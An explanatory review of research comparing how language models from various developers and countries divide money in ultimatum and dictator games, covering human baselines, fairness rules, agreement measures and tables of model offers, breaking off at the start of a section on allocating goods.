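# Agreement among language models from different developers and countries on division and fairness judgments

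## Division games, fairness rules and measures of agreement

A language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and then writes answers to whatever a user asks. Developers, the companies that train and release these models, are based in several countries, and the best-known models come from the United States and China. Over the past few years, economists and computer scientists have given language models tasks they used to give human volunteers, such as splitting a sum of money, sharing out goods, bargaining, and judging who acted wrongly in a moral dilemma. Some researchers have given the same task to models from many developers. Others have kept the model fixed and changed the prompt language, which is the language the task is written in.

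Do separately developed models recommend the same splits? Where they do not, do the differences follow the developer, the country where the developer has its headquarters, the prompt language, or the values of some human culture? "Culture" here means strictly the values or behaviour that researchers have measured in a human population. A model may well answer differently in Chinese and in English without either answer resembling what people in China or America do, in which case the difference follows language but not culture.

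Agreement between AI models matters in practice to anyone who takes a dispute to one. Two siblings who consult different assistants about an inheritance will settle more easily if both assistants propose the same split, though that split may be bad advice.

### The ultimatum game and the dictator game

Much of the evidence comes from two games that economists devised for people. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a fixed sum with a responder. The players receive those shares if the responder accepts, and nothing otherwise. In the dictator game, one player decides the split and the other has no say. Researchers usually report the result as an offer share, the percentage of the sum that the proposer or dictator offers the other player.

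Economic theory predicts that if both players in the ultimatum game care only about their own money, a proposer dividing $100 in whole dollars will offer $1. The responder will accept because the alternative is nothing, and the proposer can work this out in advance. Game theorists call this outcome a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player makes the best choice available at the time, given what will follow. In the dictator game, the dictator does not have to anticipate a response because nobody can punish them, so a self-interested dictator gives nothing.

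People play differently. *'Economic Man' in Cross-cultural Perspective*, by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, reviews earlier experiments in which university students' most common ultimatum offer was half, the mean was between 40 and 45 percent, and responders rejected offers of 20 percent about half the time. Student dictators most often give nothing, but their mean gift is 20 to 30 percent. Concern for the other player and fear of rejection both give a proposer reason to offer a decent share, but a dictator's split cannot be rejected. Someone who offers 45 percent as a proposer and 25 percent as a dictator is probably adding about 20 points to avoid rejection.

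Pooled results are similar. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, combined 75 results from 37 papers and found a mean offer of 40 percent, with responders rejecting 16 percent of offers. They found no difference between geographical regions in proposers' offers. Responders' behavior did differ by region, but only one standard measure of cultural traits could account for the difference.

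The wording of the instructions can greatly change how much people offer. In an experiment by Andersen and colleagues in villages of Northeast India, the mean offer was only 19 percent. To elicit low offers, the experimenters included in the proposer's instructions the argument that a responder who wants money should accept anything. The stakes were also unusually high, up to 20,000 rupees, or roughly 1,600 hours of local wages. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) gave ten language models nearly the same instructions, with an added request to answer as a human would. Their models should be compared with the 19 percent human baseline. Comparing them with the usual 40 percent would make an effect of the instructions look like a difference between machines and people.

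### How offers differ between human societies

A difference between models can count as cultural only if it resembles a difference between people, so it matters how much people differ.

Until the mid-1990s nearly all the players were university students, and students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem and Tokyo behaved much alike. Then the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran the ultimatum game with the Machiguenga, slash-and-burn farmers in the Peruvian Amazon, and their offers were far lower than those of students anywhere. Twelve field researchers then took the games to fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers to find out whether the Machiguenga were an exception. The players were anonymous, played once, and divided a sum worth a day or two's wages.

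*In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reported mean ultimatum offers ranging from 26 percent among the Machiguenga to 58 percent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, compared with about 44 percent in industrial societies. (A revised table in the longer paper gives 25 to 57 percent.) No society behaved as self-interest would predict. Responders varied even more than proposers. The Tsimane of Bolivia accepted all seventy offers, although nearly half were for 30 percent or less. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea rejected offers above half about as often as low ones. Henrich and his co-authors attribute these rejections to local gift-giving, in which a large present puts the receiver in debt and in a lower position. More generally, they think players related the game to a familiar situation and acted as they would in that situation.

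A society's mean offer varied with how much its people deal in markets and how far their livelihood depends on cooperation beyond the family. Together these two factors explained 68 percent of the variation between societies in the 2001 analysis and 47 percent in the longer paper. Age, sex and wealth explained almost none of it. Differences in how experimenters ran the experiments do not explain all the variation, because Henrich used the same protocol in three places and got mean offers of 26 percent from the Machiguenga, 34 percent from the Mapuche of Chile and 48 percent from students in Los Angeles.

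Nationality is a poor guide to how an individual divides money. In the pooled data, Henrich and colleagues found that group membership accounted for only about 12 percent of the variation in individual offers, so most of the variation lay between members of the same group. *Variation in Cooperative Behaviour within a Single City* (Nettle, Colléony and Cockerill, 2011) reports dictator games in two neighbourhoods of Newcastle upon Tyne, where the mean gift was close to half the stake in the affluent neighbourhood and close to a tenth in the deprived one. The games differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap between these neighbourhoods is wider than the range of mean ultimatum offers across fifteen societies.

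The link between fairness and markets is not settled either. A follow-up study by Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010), *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, again tied fairness to markets, and also to world religions. But Engel's 2011 survey of 25 years of dictator experiments found that people in less developed countries gave more. *Social preferences across different populations* points out that this appears to contradict the market finding.

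The big developers of language models work in industrial countries, and the pooled experiments show no regional difference among human proposers for their models to reflect. If an American and a Chinese model differed by 20 points in their ultimatum offers, it would therefore be hard to attribute the difference to culture.

National populations part company more clearly over luck. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022), in *Attitudes to inequality*, describe an experiment in which two online workers complete a task, one receives $6 and the other nothing, and a third person with no stake in the outcome may redistribute the money. Sometimes a lottery picked the winner. Sometimes the more productive worker won. In a further version a lottery decided, and every dollar that reached the loser destroyed another dollar. By comparing choices across the versions the researchers could estimate how many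 people in each country hold each of three views:

- Egalitarians equalise the pay whatever caused the gap.
- Meritocrats accept a gap that reflects performance but not one that reflects luck.
- Libertarians accept both.

Americans left more inequality in place than Norwegians in every version. The two countries had similar shares of meritocrats, but the United States had more libertarians and fewer egalitarians.

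The same team then ran the experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) reports that people cared far more about the cause of the inequality than about the cost of correcting it, and that countries disagreed largely about whether inequality that comes from luck is fair. The study appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in September 2026. People in China and India widely accepted inequality that comes from luck, according to *Luck or merit?*, a press notice from AlphaGalileo. Of the 60 countries, Norway chose the least inequality and China the most, according to Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*. In a related experiment, adults divided pay between two children who had done the same task. Only 19 percent of adults in Shanghai split it equally, against 62 percent in Norway, according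 to *Fair or Unfair?* from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH).

A model that had absorbed attitudes common in China should therefore let a lottery winner keep the money more often than a model that had absorbed Norwegian ones. The plain ultimatum and dictator games cannot test this prediction because the money is a windfall that neither player earned, and, as Almås and colleagues note, all these views of fairness then imply an equal split.

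### Rules for a fair division

Equal division gives everyone the same amount. Proportional division gives each person a share in proportion to some quantity, usually what they contributed or what others owe them. Need-based division gives more to whoever needs more. In practice, these rules are often hard to tell apart.

Among the Derung, a people of Yunnan in southern China, households farm together. In the upstream villages, they traditionally divide the harvest equally by household, however many workers each one sent. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A norm about harvest division is maintained by a desire to follow tradition*, turned this into an ultimatum game over 25 kilograms of rice. In one version, the proposer's household had two residents and the responder's had one, and all three worked. Equal division by household gives each household 12.5 kilograms. Division by labour gives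 the proposer's household about 16.7 kilograms and the responder's 8.3. Division by need gives the same result if need means the number of people to feed, so an offer of this split doesn't show whether the proposer was rewarding work or meeting need. Equal shares per person would also produce this split, so what counts as "equal" depends on whether the divider counts households or people.

In that version 57 percent of proposers offered half. Yet when the researchers asked 72 of the players afterwards which division was best, 52 chose division by labour. Most people were following a custom they did not favour. A language model's offers could differ from its judgements of fairness in the same way. If one study uses the question "How much do you offer?" and another uses "What split would be fair?", they may report different answers from the same model and both be correct.

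Further rules apply when people have claims on a fixed sum. In *Game theoretic analysis of a bankruptcy problem from the Talmud* (1985), Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied a principle that divides equally only the part that people dispute. Suppose an estate holds $100, and one creditor claims $100 while another claims $50. The second creditor makes no claim on $50 of the estate, so that amount goes to the first. Both claim the remaining $50, so they split it equally, which leaves the first with $75 and the second with $25. Proportional division would give them about $67 and $33, and equal division $50 each. A study that scores answers only as "equal" or "proportional" could not classify the $75 and $25 split, although it has long been considered fair.

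Researchers use another set of criteria when people divide goods that they value differently. An allocation is envy-free if nobody prefers another person's share to their own. It is equitable if everyone places the same value on their own share. A maximin allocation makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. A total-value-maximising allocation makes the sum of everyone's valuations of their own shares as large as possible, however unevenly that value is distributed.

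An invented case shows how these rules interact. Ana and Ben inherit a piano, a painting and a watch, and each spreads 100 points over the three. Ana puts 60 on the piano, 30 on the painting and 10 on the watch. Ben puts 40, 15 and 45. If Ana takes the piano and Ben the rest, each holds goods they value at 60, and the allocation is envy-free, equitable and maximin. Moving the painting to Ana raises the total from 120 to 135, but Ben drops to 45 and would prefer Ana's share, which he values at 55. If Ben instead takes the piano and Ana the rest, each holds goods they value at 40. That allocation is equitable, but each would prefer the other's share.

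### Measuring how closely two models agree

The simplest measure of agreement is the difference in mean offer share. If one model offers 48 percent on average and another offers 40, they differ by 8 percentage points. This difference is easy to read and to compare with human figures, but averages can hide disagreement. If one model always offers 40 percent and another offers 30 percent half the time and 50 percent the other half, their means are identical even though they never make the same offer.

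Overlap of answer distributions catches this. For each possible answer, take the smaller of the two models' frequencies, and add up the results:

overlap = Σ min(pᵢ, qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is how often the first model gives answer i, and qᵢ is how often the second does. The total is 1 when both models give each answer at the same rate and 0 when they have no answers in common. The pair just described scores 0. But overlap ignores how far apart different answers are. A model that always offers 49 percent and one that always offers 50 percent also score 0, unless the researcher groups nearby offers together.

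Some studies use cosine similarity, which treats each model's answers to a series of questions as an arrow in space and measures the angle between the arrows. The formula multiplies the two models' answers question by question, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two arrows:

cosine = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

A high cosine between raw offer shares is weak evidence of agreement. A score of 1 means only that the arrows point the same way, and the answers can still differ. Offers of 50, 40 and 30 percent in three situations and offers of 25, 20 and 15 percent have a cosine of 1, though one model is twice as generous as the other. Offers are also never negative, which pushes the score up whatever the models do. Offers of 50, 40 and 30 percent and offers of 30, 40 and 50 percent still score 0.92, though one set falls across the three situations while the other rises.

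For answers that fall into categories, such as "equal" and "proportional", the obvious statistic is the percentage of cases in which the models choose the same one. The trouble is that two models can match often merely because both favour one answer. Chance-corrected agreement deals with this. Cohen's kappa, the version for two raters, is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

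Suppose two models each judge 100 cases with two options, each chooses "equal" in 90 of them, and they agree on 84. If their choices were independent, both would choose "equal" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of cases and both would choose the other option in 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

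The 84 percent agreement means little because both models usually chose "equal" and rarely departed from it in the same cases. The figures imply that both chose "equal" in 82 cases and both chose something else in 2. Each model departed from equality ten times, and in eight of those cases the other model chose "equal". If each model had chosen "equal" in half the cases, chance agreement would have been 0.5, and the same 84 matches would have given a kappa of 0.68.

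The siblings with the inheritance want to know how often two assistants will give the same advice, so 84 percent is the right figure for them. A researcher who wants to know whether two models respond to the same features of a case needs kappa. A study that reports only one of the two omits important information, especially when one answer dominates. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea behind kappa to more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing answers and can count a large numerical disagreement as worse than a small one, which makes it suitable for offer shares.

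A model's consistency also limits how often it can be expected to agree with other models. Most developers' models pick their words partly at random, so a model may answer the same question differently on two occasions. For this reason, Polachek and colleagues put each version of their question to each model 150 times. If a model agrees with itself in 85 percent of cases, 84 percent agreement with another developer's model is about as much as one could expect.

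### Separating the developer from the language

Suppose a study puts a dictator game to an American model in English and to a Chinese model in Chinese, and finds offers of 48 and 36 percent. The 12-point gap could come from the models, from the languages, or from both, and no amount of repetition will tell which. A crossed design gives every model the task in every language. These figures are invented:

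| | English prompt | Chinese prompt | Language gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| American model | 48 | 40 | 8 |
| Chinese model | 44 | 36 | 8 |
| Origin gap | 4 | 4 | |

The models differ by 4 points within a column, where the language is the same, and the same model differs by 8 points between languages along a row. One-third of the 12-point difference therefore came from the models' origin and two-thirds from the language.

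Real results are rarely this neat. If the Chinese model had offered 44 percent in both languages, the language gap would have been 8 points for the American model and zero for the Chinese one. The average of 4 points would describe neither model, so researchers should report that language matters only for the American one. Translation also complicates the comparison, because a Chinese prompt that changes dollars to yuan, or uses a word for "fair" with a slightly different meaning, changes more than the language. Careful studies keep the sum and currency constant and have someone translate the prompt back into English as a check.

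Even a perfect table of this kind cannot support conclusions about countries, because it compares one American model with one Chinese model, and the two will differ in many ways besides their developers' nationality.

Release date is the clearest example. In tests by Polachek and colleagues, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro offered 2 percent in the ultimatum game, and its successor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, offered 38 percent on the same instructions, although the developer and country were the same. A researcher who compared the older Gemini model with a recent Chinese one might have concluded that American models are selfish, and using the newer Gemini model could have led to the opposite conclusion.

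Model size can confound comparisons in the same way. Developers sell large and small models under one brand, and a small model may fail to account for something that a large one does, such as the responder's ability to refuse an offer. If a comparison uses a large American model and a small Chinese one, an effect of size will look like an effect of origin.

Differences between models can also come from post-training, which follows the initial learning from text and shapes how a model answers and behaves. A developer can use it to teach a model to be polite, to refuse certain requests, or to reason at length before it replies. Two models with the same initial training can behave differently after post-training, and a developer may change its methods from one release to the next. A gap between two companies' models may therefore reflect a choice that one team made in one year rather than a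 lasting trait of the company, let alone of its country. System prompts make such gaps harder to interpret. These are instructions that a model receives before the user's message, often setting its role, and a model instructed to act as a tough negotiator will split money differently from one without that instruction.

Comparing countries reliably requires more models, and preferably more developers, since models from the same developer share so much. More answers from the same models do not help. Polachek and colleagues sought 3,000 answers from each model in their main experiment, which fixes that model's average offer quite precisely but does not show how other models from the same country would behave. A study needs several developers from each country, with models matched as far as possible for date, size and amount of reasoning before answering. It can then compare the gap between countries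 with the spread within them. If five American models range from 5 to 48 percent and five Chinese models from 3 to 45, a difference of 3 points between the two averages is not evidence of a difference between the countries.

A claim about culture also requires data from people. In the invented table, offers fall when the prompt is in Chinese. To call that a cultural effect, a researcher would need to show that Chinese players offer less than American players when given the same sum and instructions. If the Chinese players offered more, the models' offers would still change with the language of the prompt, but in the opposite direction from those of the people who speak it.

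## One-shot offers of money by models from different developers

Economists have tested models from about ten developers with the ultimatum game, and the offers range from almost nothing to almost the whole sum. Offers from a single model can also cover much of that range when the stakes or the players change, so it is hard to attribute the differences to the developers.

### Six models, four stakes and four pairings

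Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, tested six models from five developers on sixteen versions of the game. The sum was $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a person who had the money to divide, and the responder was either a person or another AI model. Each model answered each version at least 50 times, each time in a new conversation, with a proposed split and a short reason. Araujo and Uhlig started with 100 repetitions but settled on 50 because the answers varied so little.

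| Model | Developer | Mean offer | Lowest share accepted | Advice to a person facing another person, $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | OpenAI | 7.5 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 23.2 | 11.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek | 33.1 | 16.5 | 49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 44.1 | 10.0 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral | 62.3 | 46.7 | 70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Meta | 67.9 | 36.3 | 85 |

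All figures are percentages of the sum. The last column shows fitted values rather than raw averages, calculated by adding the coefficients from Araujo and Uhlig's regression with an interaction between stake and players.

Mean offers ranged from 7.5 percent for GPT-5 mini to 67.9 percent for Llama 3.2 3B. The models were an unusual mix, though. Mistral 7B and both Llamas date from 2023 and 2024, and Araujo and Uhlig ran every model except GPT-5 mini on a laptop. Few people who ask a chatbot for advice use a model as small as Llama 3.2 3B.

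In the $10 game against another AI, Llama 3.3 70B offered about 92 percent when it played for itself and about 20 percent when it advised a person, a difference of 72 points. It was the most generous of the six models when they played for themselves against other AIs, but it ranked next to GPT-5 mini when they advised people facing other people. Its very high and very low offers average to 44 percent, which is similar to what people offer.

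The other models' offers also varied with who was playing, but in different directions. DeepSeek's model offered people about half at every stake but advised users to offer an AI only about 10 percent. Gemma offered people less than it offered AIs. Higher stakes lowered the offers of DeepSeek's model, Mistral 7B and both Llamas, raised Gemma's, and did not change GPT-5 mini's. The effect was largest for Llama 3.2 3B, whose offers fell by 13 points for every tenfold increase in the sum.

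The six models therefore agree more in some versions of the game than in others. When one person faces another over $10, the models' advice ranges from 0 to 85 percent. With $10,000 at stake, the fitted values range from 6 to 54 percent, a much smaller but still wide disagreement.

Araujo and Uhlig also asked each model for the lowest share it would accept as responder. GPT-5 mini would accept almost any share, while Mistral 7B's minimum was close to half. Llama 3.2 3B also required half, except when it played for itself against another AI, where it accepted small amounts. The two models that offered the most as proposers also required the most as responders, and every model offered more on average than it required. If GPT-5 mini made its average offer to Mistral 7B, Mistral would normally refuse and both would get nothing.

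GPT-5 mini comes closest to the self-interested proposer of economic theory, but this doesn't make it a good adviser. Araujo and Uhlig estimated that a user who followed its advice against another person would lose about 92 percent of what they could have earned, assuming that people reject any offer below 25 percent. Real responders are more lenient than that, since about half of them accept 20 percent, but few would accept 2 percent.

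### Why a proposer would offer more than half

Araujo and Uhlig call offers well above half the "altruistic" mode. In the January 2026 text, they suspected that these offers result from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that uses people's ratings to steer the model toward answers they like. They suggested that this training may teach a model to be polite at the expense of the person it works for.

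In a later version of the abstract, for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Araujo and Uhlig instead attribute the altruistic offers to acceptance risk, the danger that the responder refuses and nobody gets paid. The January text already contained the evidence for this. Many of the models' stated reasons described rejection as the main thing to avoid and a large offer as the safest way to end up with something. In one of them, Mistral 7B advised a person to keep $1 and give an AI $9.

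The two accounts predict different offers when the other player cannot refuse. Offers should stay high if post-training makes some models generous, but fall sharply if those models offer more only to avoid rejection.

The risk of rejection, however, is a poor reason to offer more than half. Out of $100, an even split leaves the proposer with $50, and an offer of $60 leaves $40. Even if the $60 offer is certain to be accepted, it earns more on average only if responders reject an even split more than one time in five, because 0.8 × 50 = 40. For Mistral's offer of $9 out of $10 to earn more than an even split, responders would have to reject the even split more than four times in five. In the pooled human experiments, responders rejected only 16 percent of all offers, including the low ones. The risk of rejection can therefore explain why a model offers 40 percent instead of 1 percent, but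 it can explain an offer of 90 percent only if the model greatly overestimates that risk.

The models may have misjudged the game. In some of their stated reasons they called it zero-sum, but both players lose money if the offer is rejected. In others they appealed to "tit-for-tat", a strategy for repeated games, although this game has only one round. Araujo and Uhlig also warn that a stated reason may not be what produced the offer. A better test is to remove the responder's power to reject and see whether the offers change.

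### Ten models with and without the threat of rejection

Polachek and colleagues tested ten models on the ultimatum game and the dictator game. Each model faced five stakes, from 20 to 200,000 rupees, and started with either no money or 493 rupees. The instructions argued for a low offer and were nearly the same as those that had brought human offers down to 19 percent.

The table averages the four stakes that the human players also faced. The dictator averages are worked out from the results for each stake.

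| Model | Developer | Dictator game | Ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | OpenAI | 14 | 28 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 49 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 46 | 34 |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 31 | 45 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 8 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 24 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 4 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 39 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 0 | 4 |
| Kimi K1.5 | Moonshot AI | 37 | 6 |

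Two of the model labels are doubtful, because the version codes that Polachek and colleagues list for "Opus 4.1" and "GPT-5.1" are those of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

Only five of the ten models offered more when the other player could refuse: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. The risk of refusal plausibly explains part of the increase. Four of them added between 13 and 16 percentage points in the ultimatum game, even though their gifts in the dictator game ranged from 4 to 31 percent. These averages overstate the agreement, because the increase can vary with the amount at stake. GPT-5.1 added 4 points at 20 rupees and 30 points at 2,000.

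The other five gave more as dictators than they offered as proposers, which makes no strategic sense because only a proposer's offer can be rejected. GPT-4 gave almost half as dictator but offered less than a quarter as proposer. Polachek and colleagues take this as a failure to tell the two games apart. The instructions may also have contributed, because the ultimatum version includes a long argument that the responder should accept any positive amount. A model that takes this as advice has a reason to offer less in that game.

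In the ultimatum game, the two Chinese models made similar offers, 4 percent from DeepSeek-R1 and 6 percent from Kimi K1.5, well below those of the human players and most of the American models. They differed by 37 points in the dictator game, where DeepSeek-R1 gave essentially nothing at any stake and Kimi K1.5 gave between 25 and 47 percent. Testing only the ultimatum game might therefore have led researchers to mistakenly infer a Chinese style of play.

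Models with similar average offers in the ultimatum game still behaved differently. DeepSeek-R1 most commonly offered 1 rupee but often offered more. In one published example, its written reasoning before answering alternates between 1 rupee, which the instructions recommend, and 5 to 8 rupees, which it describes as normal among people. Kimi K1.5's offers were more erratic across stakes. It offered 5 percent of 20 rupees, 19 percent of 2,000 rupees, and less than 1 percent at each of the other three stakes.

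Human offers in the original experiment fell steadily from 24 percent at the lowest stake to 12 percent at 20,000 rupees. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose offers also fell at every step, starting from 6 percent. The other models' offers sometimes rose and sometimes fell as the stake increased.

### Larger and newer models

Without instructions that argue for a low offer, large models from 2025 gave more moderate answers. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (Neuman, Coleman and Shah, 2025) asked models from eight developers how they would divide $100 with a player who could refuse, and which offers they would refuse themselves.

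| Model | Developer | Offer | Rejects offers below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | $25 | $1 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | $30 | $20 |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | Perplexity | $30 | $20 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | Mistral | $40 | $10 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | $40 | $20 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | $45 | $20 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | $50 | $20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | $57 | $20 |

The models' average offer was just under $40, almost exactly the human average, but the offers of two different models picked at random from the eight would differ by about $13 on average. The models agreed more as responders, with six of the eight using $20 as their cutoff. Textbooks give roughly the same figure for when people start to refuse offers, so the models may just have learned the same fact about human players.

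Neuman and colleagues report a single offer from each model, given alongside answers to other ethics questions, and present it as a description, not an estimate of the model's typical behaviour. One offer per model is too few to show whether the $12 difference between Claude's and Gemini's offers would recur if the models were asked again.

*Is AI Becoming More Human?* (Gu, 2026) has far more data on the same point. It repeated the design of Araujo and Uhlig with five consumer products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro. All five proposed between 30 and 47 percent, and none showed the extremes of the earlier experiment. All five also offered people 4 to 25 points more than they offered AIs, whereas Gemma had done the reverse in the earlier experiment.

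The comparison cannot establish Gu's conclusion that alignment training has pulled models toward human norms, though the conclusion may be right. The consumer products Gu tested differ from the six earlier models in size, date and the hidden instructions that such products add, and any of these differences could have narrowed the range. GPT-5 mini, a recent model with plenty of post-training, made the most selfish offers of the earlier six. Google makes two of the five products, so they do not come from five independent developers.

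Other recent results leave it uncertain whether models converge. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that only one of twelve models matched the human average of 40 percent in the ultimatum game, and that none matched human giving in the dictator game. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) ran 25 models from seven developers through 38 games, many of them over several rounds. Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 percent in the ultimatum game, and OpenAI's newest models offered less.

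### Envy and guilt in the Fehr-Schmidt model

Some researchers describe models by the preferences that could lie behind their offers. The usual tool is a utility function that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the player chooses the outcome with the highest number. If a player receives x and the other player receives y, the player's utility is

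U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

The envy parameter α is how much utility a player loses for each dollar they are behind the other player, and the guilt parameter β is how much they lose for each dollar they are ahead. Both are zero for a purely selfish player. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) gives typical human values of 0.6 to 1.0 for envy and 0.2 to 0.3 for guilt.

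Envy determines which offers a responder refuses. Take an offer of s from a sum of P. Accepting gives the responder s but leaves them P − 2s behind, and refusing gives zero. The two are equally good when s = α(P − 2s), so

α = s / (P − 2s)

A responder who accepts no less than $20 out of $100 has an envy parameter of 20/60, or 0.33. Six of the eight models that Neuman and colleagues questioned fit this description. Mistral Medium 3.1 has a parameter of about 0.13 and Llama 4 Maverick 0.01. The formula is very sensitive near an even split, so a large gap in estimated envy can reflect a modest gap in behaviour. For example, the average thresholds of Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B are 36 and 47 percent, but their envy parameters are 1.3 and 7.1.

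With guilt, the trouble runs the other way, and almost identical parameters can produce opposite splits. Suppose a dictator has $100 and gives away g dollars, up to half. The dictator keeps 100 − g and is ahead by 100 − 2g, so

U = (100 − g) − β(100 − 2g) = 100(1 − β) + (2β − 1)g

Each dollar given away costs the dictator one dollar and narrows the gap by two, so it changes the dictator's utility by 2β − 1 until the split is even. If β is above 0.5, this change is positive and the dictator gives half, because giving more would cost more money and add envy. If β is below 0.5, the change is negative and the dictator gives nothing. If β is exactly 0.5, all gifts from zero to half give the dictator the same utility.

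With β = 0.51, keeping everything is worth 49 and an even split is worth 50, so the dictator shares equally. With β = 0.49, keeping everything is worth 51 and the even split is still worth 50, so the dictator keeps it all. Raising β from 0.51 to 0.95 doesn't change the gift. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) gives an equivalent formula, in which a player who is ahead has utility (1 − β)x + βy. The gift changes at β = 0.5 because above that point the other player's dollar counts for more than the dictator's own.

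The threat of rejection makes the jump smaller. If the responder refuses anything below $20, a proposer with β = 0.49 has to offer $20 and one with β = 0.51 offers $50. The gap between them shrinks from $50 in the dictator game to $30, although neither proposer's preferences have changed. Two models can therefore make more similar offers in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game.

The published guilt estimates for language models in *LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) need care because the formula behind them measures guilt in reverse. Ross and colleagues had models split sums of $2 to $10 in an ultimatum game. The six models that passed a simple arithmetic test offered 46 to 62 percent on average, a narrow range compared with later experiments. The paper then set guilt equal to 1 minus the average offer share. It cites an experiment by Blanco, Engelmann and Normann for the method,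 but that experiment applied the formula to a different choice, between a lopsided split and equal payoffs of varying size. For ultimatum offers, the formula gives the maximum guilt parameter, 1, to a proposer who offers nothing and 0 to one who offers everything.

This formula gives GPT-4, which offered 46 percent, a guilt parameter of 0.54, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which offered 62 percent, a parameter of 0.38. Gemini 1.0 Pro offered 51 percent, so its parameter is 0.49, which implies that it would give nothing as the dictator in a dictator game.

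The same problem probably affects Corazzini and colleagues' estimates for Google's Gemma-7B, which are 0.454 for envy and 0.542 for guilt. They found it striking that guilt exceeded envy, the reverse of the human pattern. But the backward formula would give this guilt figure for an average offer of about 46 percent, in line with the 46 to 48 percent they report for Gemma in a variant of the game. Human proposers who offer 40 percent would score 0.60 on the same formula, more than double the human benchmark, so the contrast between machine and human guilt may come entirely from the method.

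Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) used a sounder approach in *What Do LLMs Want?*, estimating parameters such as inequality aversion from dictator-style choices while allowing for randomness in the answers. They studied ten models that anyone can download, from Mistral, Microsoft, Google, Meta and the research institute AllenAI. Most of the models split the money about evenly, and their estimated aversion to inequality was stronger than people usually show. This is one of the clearer cases of agreement across developers, but the models moved toward self-interest when the same choice was presented as a currency exchange.

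Allowing for randomness turns the sudden jump at the 0.5 threshold into a slope, because a slightly noisy player will pick each of two options worth almost the same about half the time. Randomness does not explain every result, however. In the experiment by Polachek and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half of 20 rupees and exactly 20 percent of 2,000 rupees, every time. The Fehr-Schmidt function predicts that a dictator will divide both sums in the same proportion, and it cannot account for a steady gift of 20 percent. It also cannot explain Llama 3.2 3B's offers of more than half. For many language models, then, envy and guilt parameters roughly summarize some answers but would predict new ones poorly.

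### Differences within a developer and between developers

The best current estimate for popular assistants comes from Gu's experiment, where average offers lay within 17 points of each other and inside the normal human range. Two people who consult different assistants will probably both hear that the proposer should offer somewhat less than half, though the exact amount is likely to differ. Agreement is much weaker among small models, and among large ones whose instructions push them to offer as little as possible.

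Knowing which company developed a model helps little in predicting its offer. Among the eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the ultimatum results of Polachek and colleagues, two models from the same company differ by 15.6 points on average, and two from different companies differ by 15.7. In the dictator game, the figures are 21.4 points within a company and 20.8 between companies. The sample is small, and most of the pairs from one company combine an older release with a newer one. Still, if each company had its own lasting view of a fair split, its models should be closer to one another than to a competitor's, which these results don't show. Meta's two models in the experiment by Araujo and Uhlig differed by 24 points, even though they were released within months of each other.

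Affonso makes the best case for a developer effect, though mostly from a different kind of game, the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do best together if both cooperate but each gains by betraying the other. Anthropic's four large models cooperated between 69 and 71.5 percent of the time, and Affonso found that the developer predicted cooperation better than size or generation did. Yet Anthropic's two small models cooperated only about 40 percent of the time, while OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5 to 54 percent and Google's from 8 to 57 percent. The large models that a company releases around the same time may well behave alike even if its models as a whole do not.

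The companies' order by generosity also changes between experiments, with OpenAI's model offering the least of the three in one and the most in another. In Neuman and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered $57 out of $100, Claude Opus offered $45 and GPT-5 offered $30. In Polachek and colleagues' experiment, with its discouraging instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered 38 percent, Claude Opus offered 20 percent and the model they call GPT-5.1, which was probably GPT-5, offered 45 percent.

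## Allocating goods among people who value them differently

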